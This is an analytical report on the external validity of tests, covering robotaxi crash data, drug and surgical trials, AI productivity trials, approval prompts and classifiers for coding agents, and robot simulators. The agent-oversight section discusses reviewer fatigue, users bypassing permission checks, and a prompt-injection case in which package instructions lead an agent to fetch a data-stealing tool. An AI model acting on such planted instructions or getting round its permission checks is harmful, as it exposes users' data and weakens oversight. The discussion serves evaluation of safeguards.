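The latest peer-reviewed analysis that Waymo cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares the rates of eleven types of crash with human benchmarks for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Jang notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

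Waymo has continued the comparison on a public website using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These are Waymo's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the "maybe" cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64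 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

This study is a preprint and depends on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. The other companies release little or none, so nobody can make the same calculation for them. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

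The pattern of crashes fits the 2021 simulations fairly well. Waymo's website reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer involving a single vehicle, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Being struck from behind was also the weak point in the simulations, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid it.

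Jang covered all operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. For every 100 fairly serious crashes in which someone hit an automated vehicle from behind, there were about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit someone else from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. A driving style that makes collisions from behind more likely, such as abrupt braking, could partly explain this, but Jang found no sign of that in the data. Jang used a language model to classify crash types from the operators' own descriptions, and its labels tended to reflect the operators' point of view. In 26 crashes the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact.

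The road record agrees only loosely with the simulations. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one Arizona suburb and used an older version of the software, while the road record consists mostly of injury crashes in five areas. The road record is also still inconclusive on deaths, which were the subject of the forecast. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. By the 3/n bound, that is compatible with a rate of up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate of about 2.2 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo says that even its current mileage is too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

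### Disputes over the benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area.

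Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark. It is 47% lower than the other benchmark, but that comparison is unfair to Waymo because its figure includes injuries that were never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues counted both sides more consistently, over a shorter period, and their figures give a 76% reduction. Waymo's rate is lower in all three comparisons, but anyone using these numbers to predict injuries in a new city should be wary of quoting just one.

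Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes had nobody in them. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had a passenger. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for how often its cars crash, but empty cars still explain part of the difference in injuries.

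The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for estimating how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, having fewer crashes than the average human does not make a system safe.

### What public roads exposed

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Through field monitoring, it found the first known case, which occurred on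 22 September, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

The old feature caused no known trouble until the predictions changed, so to find the fault, a test would have had to combine the two in a car already waiting beside a bus. The August release may not explain all the violations. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before that release. In its first investigation, NHTSA had thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

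Waymo tested the repair before installing it, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

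At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This preliminary account is from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The exchange was much like an approval prompt. A test of the driving software alone could have counted it as a success, since the car stopped and sent the right question.

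The crash rates above do not include the violations that Waymo described in the recall, because none of them led to a collision. Crash rates also do not reflect what happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

Two further recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA warned in one that the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and in the other that they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and on freeways while it worked on permanent repairs. Floods and roadworks are common, and a simulator could include both, but it is hard to know in advance which ordinary situations the software will get wrong.

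### Antilock brakes, emergency braking and partial automation

Older safety devices have longer records, and antilock brakes are the best-known disappointment. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking. In track tests, cars with antilock brakes usually stopped sooner on wet surfaces, and the driver could still steer while braking hard. In a long-term evaluation for NHTSA, published in 2009, Kahane and Dang found almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with antilock brakes had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, but they ran off the road more often. Non-fatal crashes fell modestly.

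One disputed explanation is driver adaptation, the idea that people who feel safer take more risks. In a study of Munich taxis, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a cab had, judged that drivers with antilock brakes drove less cautiously. But taxi drivers know their cars unusually well, and many ordinary owners may not have known which brakes they had. Adaptation also does not readily explain why some types of fatal crash became rarer while others became more common.

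Another possible explanation is that drivers swerve in a panic. A car with locked wheels slides straight ahead even if the driver turns the steering wheel, but antilock brakes let the driver keep steering, so a swerve can take the car off the road. However, drivers who braked and swerved in NHTSA's own track experiments seldom left the road, so this explanation is also uncertain.

Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent, has done much better. Carmakers and NHTSA have studied it through PARTS, a partnership that combines carmakers' records of which cars have the system with police reports of crashes. Its researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often other drivers hit them from behind. The second figure serves as a rough measure of exposure to traffic, much as in Jang's analysis. The researchers found large reductions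 in the crashes the system is meant to prevent, and newer cars did better than older ones.

According to Waymo's website, the reduction is about 50% and these crashes make up about a quarter of the total. Halving them therefore prevents at most about one crash in eight. The track test closely resembles the real event, since in both a car approaches an obstacle and either brakes in time or does not. The system also needs nothing from the driver and acts only in the last moments, so drivers probably adapt to it less than to a feature they use throughout a journey.

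Partial automation steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2024 IIHS reported little evidence that it prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent in the same cars. Crash records often don't show whether the driver had switched the system on, so IIHS could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Drivers may also pay less attention when the car does most of the driving, which could cancel out any benefit from steadier steering.

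### Credibility assessment for virtual tests

Regulators have not responded by rejecting simulation, because nobody could run every dangerous scenario on a track. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) allow manufacturers to submit virtual tests, provided they also show that the simulation is credible. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach. They assess a simulation on five properties:

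- capability: what it can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces measurements from physical tests
- correctness: whether its data and code are sound
- usability: whether the people running it have suitable training and procedures
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the particular system and conditions under assessment

A manufacturer might run the same emergency stop on a track and in the simulator, then compare the speeds, distances and braking forces. The manufacturer should choose the measures and the acceptable error before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any match can look close enough. It also has to find out which inputs affect the outcome most and estimate how uncertain they are. If a small change in assumed tyre grip turns a near miss into a crash, the manufacturer needs to measure grip accurately. The approval authority can review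 this evidence and check it against physical tests.

Such validation is a much better reason to trust a simulation than its mileage, but it covers only the behavior that was compared. A simulator that reproduces braking on a dry track may still model poorly how an impatient driver reacts to a hesitant robotaxi. The results also depend on which scenarios are simulated. Even a perfect simulator would not have revealed the school-bus fault if nobody had simulated a car waiting beside a stopped bus.

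## Selected participants and expert operators

A test can mislead because of the people in it, even if it reproduces every physical detail of ordinary use. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, says a trial is clinically useful only if its result applies to a definable group of patients in a particular setting. He complains that journals, funders and regulators seem to give this low priority.

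The people in a test can differ from everyone else in four ways. Eligibility rules keep some people out. Only some eligible people volunteer. The people who deliver the intervention, such as surgeons or security engineers, may be unusually skilled. And people may be more attentive than usual because they know they are being watched, which is called the Hawthorne effect. These differences need different remedies. Researchers can relax the eligibility rules but can't make people volunteer, and recruiting a more typical group doesn't remove the effect of being watched.

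### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone helps patients with severe heart failure, but it can raise the potassium in their blood to a level that stops the heart. The danger is greater for patients with poor kidney function and for those who take ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999) reported the RALES trial, which randomly assigned 1,663 patients to the drug or a placebo. Spironolactone cut deaths by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), and the investigators stopped the trial early because of this benefit.

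*14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of Pfizer's label for the drug, describes the trial's strict conditions. Investigators excluded anyone whose potassium was already high (above 5.0 milliequivalents per litre) or whose creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, was above 2.5 milligrams per decilitre. They tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Severe high potassium was rare under these conditions, occurring in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*.

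Doctors in Ontario took up the drug as soon as the results appeared. For *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked the prescription and hospital records of more than 1.3 million older residents. The figures below are for those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
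|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated 560 extra admissions and 73 extra hospital deaths in 2001 alone. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weak evidence that the drug had stopped working. The extra prescriptions reached roughly one patient in nine, so even a 30% cut in deaths among those patients would have lowered the overall death rate by only 3% or 4%.

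Some of the harm probably came from treating people whom RALES would have excluded. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes an American study in which 31% of patients on spironolactone had creatinine or potassium levels above the trial's limits. Patients in ordinary care were also older. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* reports an average age of 78 for its patients, compared with 65 in RALES.

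Monitoring may have mattered at least as much. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found that among the same kind of patients in Tayside, Scotland, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 patients between early 1999 and late 2001. But hospital admissions for high potassium remained few, and the rate of dangerously high potassium in outpatient tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients. Doctors doubled the number of potassium tests on people taking the drug, so testing roughly kept pace with prescribing.

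Wei and colleagues expected this result because they believed their region managed the drug better than Canada did. They also didn't adjust for differences between patients, and Tayside is only one region. Even so, the contrast with Ontario suggests that RALES tested a drug together with a schedule of blood tests, and that many doctors adopted only the drug. A company could make the same mistake with an agent safeguard. If its security team reads the logs every day during a trial, the result applies to the safeguard and the team together, but customers may install only the safeguard.

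### Carotid surgery outside the trials

Carotid endarterectomy is an operation to clear fatty deposits from an artery in the neck. It prevents strokes but can also cause them, so its value depends heavily on the surgeon. Two large trials, NASCET and ACAS, showed that it helped selected patients at hospitals with an excellent record. ACAS also reviewed each surgeon's last 50 operations and approved 117 of the 164 who applied.

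Wennberg and colleagues (1998) compared the death rates in these trials with those of all 113,300 patients who had the operation under Medicare in 1992 and 1993:

| Setting | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS | 0.1% |
| NASCET | 0.6% |
| Medicare, hospitals that took part in the trials | 1.4% |
| Medicare, other hospitals with many such operations | 1.7% |
| Medicare, other hospitals with an average number | 1.9% |
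| Medicare, other hospitals with few | 2.5% |

The death rate was well above the trial figures even at the hospitals that ran the trials, so the choice of hospital can't explain that part of the gap. Medicare patients are mostly 65 or older, and nobody had screened them against the trials' entry criteria. Some of their surgeons may not have operated in the trials.

The differences between hospitals are more likely to reflect skill and practice. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 43% lower at trial hospitals than at hospitals that did few of the operations. It was only 15% lower than at the busiest hospitals outside the trials, and the confidence interval for that reduction reached zero.

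These differences are large enough to change whether the operation is worthwhile. A notice from the National Library of Medicine says that surgery in ACAS lowered the five-year risk of stroke by 5.8 percentage points, and that this benefit depends on surgeons keeping their rate of serious complications below 3%. If a surgeon's complication rate were three points higher than in the trial, about half the benefit would disappear. *Who Should Operate in Carotid Disease?* notes that surgery in ACAS was safer than angiography, an X-ray exam of the arteries. By 2003 to 2006, the operation's 30-day death rate among Medicare patients was 1.2%, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, still twice the rate in NASCET.

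A trial result can even reverse when less practised surgeons adopt a new technique. *The Integration of Surgical Quality Assurance* describes a trial of keyhole surgery to remove the oesophagus, in which patients at five expert centres had far fewer lung complications than with open surgery. When hospitals across the Netherlands adopted the technique, lung complications and repeat operations increased. The paper concludes that the trial has no validity in ordinary practice. That seems too strong, because the increase came right after the rollout, when many surgeons were still learning.

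### Drivers who stopped watching

In about 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent some Google employees cars that could drive themselves on highways. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that a camera in the car was filming them. They soon stopped watching anyway. One turned around at highway speed to look for a laptop in the back seat. Google gave up on cars that rely on their owners to take over and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

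These volunteers worked for the company, had heard its warnings and were on camera, all of which should have made them more careful than ordinary owners. A test on a favourable group like this is most informative when the group fails. Even these volunteers stopped paying attention, so Google had good reason to expect the same of its customers.

Hiring professionals doesn't solve the problem either. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed both her distraction and Uber's poor supervision. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the footage from a camera pointed at the driver.

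A single death isn't enough to estimate how often safety drivers lose concentration, but it shows that neither training nor a camera guarantees attention during a long, uneventful drive. An engineer who has approved harmless commands all afternoon can lose concentration in a similar way.

### Chatbots and members of the public

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized study of chatbots as medical advisers. They gave members of the British public short descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

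The chatbots identified a relevant condition in nearly every case when the researchers gave them the full description. Participants who used the same chatbots identified one in only a minority of cases, no more often than the control group. They often left out important symptoms, or the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and they didn't choose it.

In the test without participants, the researchers acted as expert operators by supplying complete and relevant information. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are ill might describe their symptoms more fully or be too worried to describe them well.

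### Developers who would not work without AI

Expert operators can also make a tool look worse than it would in ordinary use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

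The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they may have had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but point out that this task was artificial and that the models' training data probably included many similar examples. Neither study's result would be a safe prediction for an average programmer on an average task.

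METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers than in the first trial refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

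Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

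Holding tasks back before they are randomly assigned keeps the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, but narrows what the result applies to. Abandoning tasks after assignment is worse because it can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the hard ones, the tasks completed without AI were easier than those completed with it, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

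A trial of approval prompts would probably have the same recruitment problem. People who find the prompts unbearable would refuse to join, leaving participants who are unusually patient.

### Paid testers and dangerous commands

The largest published test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It announced in August that an action classifier would replace the prompts by default for most individual and small-team customers. For the test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

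Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic also checked how its classifier judged the same commands. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

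| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests that a human reviewer would add little to the classifier. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught six, compared with about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection from using both.

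Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers may also have contributed. The announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's timing was random. If it appeared late mainly for people who had clicked through many prompts quickly, the 5% would partly reflect their haste, and they might have missed the command at the start too.

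The study reports no false-alarm rate for either side. Without knowing how often the testers refused harmless commands, we can't tell whether they could recognize dangerous ones at all. A tester who refused every seventh command without reading it would have blocked about 14% of the dangerous ones, roughly the same share as the actual group.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This suggests that people use their judgment when a request is infrequent and describes something they care about.

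Like the override rate for drug alerts, the approval rate is a poor measure of how many dangers people catch. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, they approve about 97% of all prompts whether they catch every dangerous one or none.

The 97% also excludes everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. The people who still see prompts may therefore be more cautious than the average user, or may just not have changed their settings yet.

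### Whether testers are more or less careful than users

The study may well understate how careful real users are. The testers had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and they were working in a test environment. Some may have noticed the dangerous command and assumed, correctly, that it could do no damage. They also knew little about the project, whereas someone who has spent years on a database will probably react to a command that deletes it. And people who are paid to complete a session may see a prompt mainly as an obstacle.

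But the testers may have been more careful than most users. They knew someone was evaluating them, and they tested software for a living. The command was clearly dangerous, while many real accidents start with one that looks reasonable, such as deleting a branch that turns out to belong to a colleague. A regular user may also have approved thousands of prompts over several months without a problem, which a single paid session can't reproduce.

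The most serious of these problems is probably that the testers had nothing at stake, which removed their main reason to read a prompt. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what users catch in their own projects, and it could be too high or too low. The comparison with the classifier is more reliable. To match the classifier on commands this obvious, real users would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did, which seems unlikely for people who approve prompts out of habit. An expert who reads every command could quite possibly match it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

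Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and was announcing a change to its default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which partly protects the human figure from bias. But the announcement doesn't list the commands, and the 89% would overstate the classifier's performance if the commands closely resembled the examples in its own rules. Anthropic's other evidence includes a 17% miss rate on recorded actions and a comparison of flagged real sessions, but the company also produced both of these.

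The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as the announcement, he asks for more independent confirmation, particularly of the claim that the classifier stops attacks through planted instructions. He doubts that any such classifier could catch an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download a harmless-sounding tool that steals data.

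### Reweighting to a target population

When a test includes the right kinds of people or sessions but in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct the result by reweighting it. They divide the test into groups, called strata, and measure the effect in each one. They then weight each stratum by its share of the target population, meaning the people or sessions they want to know about:

effect in target population = sum over all strata of (effect in stratum × share of stratum in target population)

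Take the testers' two rates, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose that every dangerous command in a short session comes early and every one in a long session comes late, and that the two kinds of session are equally risky. With two invented mixes of sessions, the share of dangerous commands that people catch is:

| Short sessions | Long sessions | Calculation | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
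| 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 17% + 0.10 × 5% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 17% + 0.60 × 5% | 9.8% |

A company whose engineers leave agents running all day should therefore expect less from approval prompts than one whose engineers ask for quick edits, even if both groups are equally careful. Sessions without prompts can form another stratum, with a rate of zero. If they made up a quarter of all sessions, as in Anthropic's figures, the two results would fall to about 12% and 7%.

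Reweighting a test's results can't show what would happen in a group that the test left out. RALES had no patients with creatinine above 2.5, so no weighting of its results can show what spironolactone does to such patients. The same is true of the developers who refused to join METR's second trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) assumes values for the missing developers and tasks, and arrives at a 20% speedup. According to the post, these values were chosen on the high side to explore how large the problem could be, and aren't best guesses.

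Giving more weight to the long sessions also cannot correct for conditions that all participants shared. All 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated, and none was protecting their own work, so the result would still be an estimate for people in that situation.

The strata also have to capture the differences that affect the result. If hasty testers account for part of the drop from 17% to 5%, the drop would be smaller for careful engineers, and the 9.8% estimate would be too low for a company that employs them. Reweighting magnifies the random error in any stratum that was small in the test but is common in the target population. If only 40 testers had reached 50 prompts, a 5% rate would mean that two of them blocked the command, and one more block would have raised the rate to 7.5%.

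Even a close match with field data doesn't prove that an adjustment has worked. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce the RALES trial by choosing similar patients from ordinary care. Just over 80% of those who took spironolactone were alive after a year, almost the same share as in the trial. But when the researchers compared them with closely matched patients who didn't take it, the drug appeared to increase deaths substantially, probably because doctors had given it to people who were sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

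## Measuring how well a robot simulator predicts the real world

Robotics researchers can run the same software on the same task from the same starting position, once in a simulator and once on a real robot. With enough of these paired runs, they can measure how well the simulator predicts the robot's real results, rather than trusting it because it looks realistic. Doctors can't make the same comparison, because a patient who takes a drug in a trial can't go back and take it in ordinary care instead.

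### From realism to paired runs

In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey looked for ways to narrow the reality gap between simulated and physical robots. They used artificial evolution to develop controllers for a small simulated robot on two wheels, which had to avoid obstacles or drive towards a light. They tried different amounts of random noise in the simulation, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot. The two behaved most alike when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. A controller that develops without noise can come to rely on a precision that no real sensor has. (Later researchers went further and randomized the simulator's properties on purpose.)

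In 2020 Kadian and colleagues tested a much more realistic simulator called Habitat, in which software agents learn to navigate scanned copies of real buildings. They ran the same agents in a virtual copy of a laboratory and on a robot in the real one. With the simulator settings from a 2019 research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The competition's rankings were therefore a poor guide to which agent would do best on a robot.

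The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot can't. Kadian and colleagues then tuned the simulator's settings, which raised the correlation to 0.844. That figure may be slightly too high, because settings chosen to match one set of real runs usually match the next set less well.

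Nobody would have found this flaw by looking at the images, and it might not have mattered for a hand-written controller. But training rewards whatever works in the simulator, so an agent trained there long enough is likely to find the simulator's mistakes.

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, blame poor correlation with reality for the fact that researchers seldom use simulators to evaluate policies. A policy here is the software that turns a robot's camera images into movements. Their own study shows how paired runs work in practice:

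1. They trained four kinds of policy on demonstrations from a real robot only. The tasks were packing a plush toy into a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block into position.
2. They scanned the workspace with a phone to reproduce its appearance, and used videos of someone handling the objects to estimate how they bend and stretch.
3. They fixed a set of starting positions and used it in both settings. On the real table, an operator lined up each object with an overlay of the simulated scene on the live camera picture.
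4. They compared success rates. People judged the real attempts, and software judged the simulated ones.

They also tested checkpoints, copies of a policy saved at earlier stages of its training. Simulated and real success rose together as training went on, and they matched more closely than they did with versions of the rope and block tasks in IsaacLab, a standard simulator.

### Three measures of agreement

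Suppose that researchers test N policies. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with R̄ and S̄ as the averages. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it depends only on their order. Swapping two neighbouring policies changes ρ by the same amount whether their performance is nearly equal or far apart.

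To take the size of a mistake into account, Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[i and j are ordered differently in simulation and reality]

The last term is 1 if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the wrongly ordered partner with the largest difference in real success, then averages these differences over all policies. Lower is better. For example:

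| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 (with B) |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 (with A) |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, and their real success rates differ by 0.2. MMRV is therefore (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.133, while r is about 0.80 and ρ is 0.5. If A's real success rate had been 0.61, ρ would still be 0.5, but MMRV would fall to 0.007, because choosing B over A would lower the real success rate by only 0.01.

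### High correlations in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 report very high correlations between simulated and real-world results. Two of them compare their simulator results with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on the same type of real robot.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes that run in standard physics simulators. Its manipulation tests covered three general-purpose policies from the π family and a set of CAP models, which each do one task. For picking up objects, simulated results correlated at 0.96 with the results of 752 real attempts from RoboArena, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Correlations were also positive for opening and closing things such as drawers, but they were less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

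The virtual rooms aren't copies of the laboratories, so the simulated and real runs weren't paired. That makes the agreement stronger evidence that rankings carry over to new places. But it can't show whether the simulator predicts success rates accurately, partly because the real scores included credit for partial success.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a video model trained on robot recordings. The model predicts the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action, and the policy reacts to the predicted image as if it came from a camera. Each run starts from the first images of a real RoboArena attempt. Across eight policies and 4,186 simulated runs, simulated and real results correlated at r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970.

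The predicted video sometimes goes wrong, for instance when an object disappears from the gripper. Jeon and colleagues therefore had a language model score each run's progress from 0 to 5 and told it to credit what the policy achieved before the video went wrong. This is fairer than counting every such run as a failure, but the result also depends on how well the language model distinguishes the policy's mistakes from the simulator's.

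### Right order, wrong level

None of the three measures shows whether the simulated success rates are too high or too low overall. If a simulator halved every real success rate in the earlier example, the three policies would score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15. Both correlations would be 1 and MMRV would be 0, but anyone who took the scores literally would think the best policy fails more often than it succeeds.

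Recent simulators have both overestimated and underestimated real success. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a virtual copy of a robot's workspace from a short video. It tests three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and putting a banana and a peach on a plate, with 15 trials per policy and task. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was 0 for both tasks. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case except one, where a weak policy did equally badly in both settings.

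With 15 trials, each success is worth 6.7 percentage points, so each of these differences amounts to only one or two trials and could, on its own, be due to chance. But all five go the same way, which would happen only about once in 32 times if the simulator were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate real-world success.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) found a small error in the other direction. Their simulator is also a video model, trained on about 600 recorded episodes per task. They ran four kinds of policy and their checkpoints from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks, in the simulator and on the robot. Scores in the two settings were strongly correlated on all four tasks. They tended to be slightly higher in the simulator, except on the task of pushing a T-shaped block.

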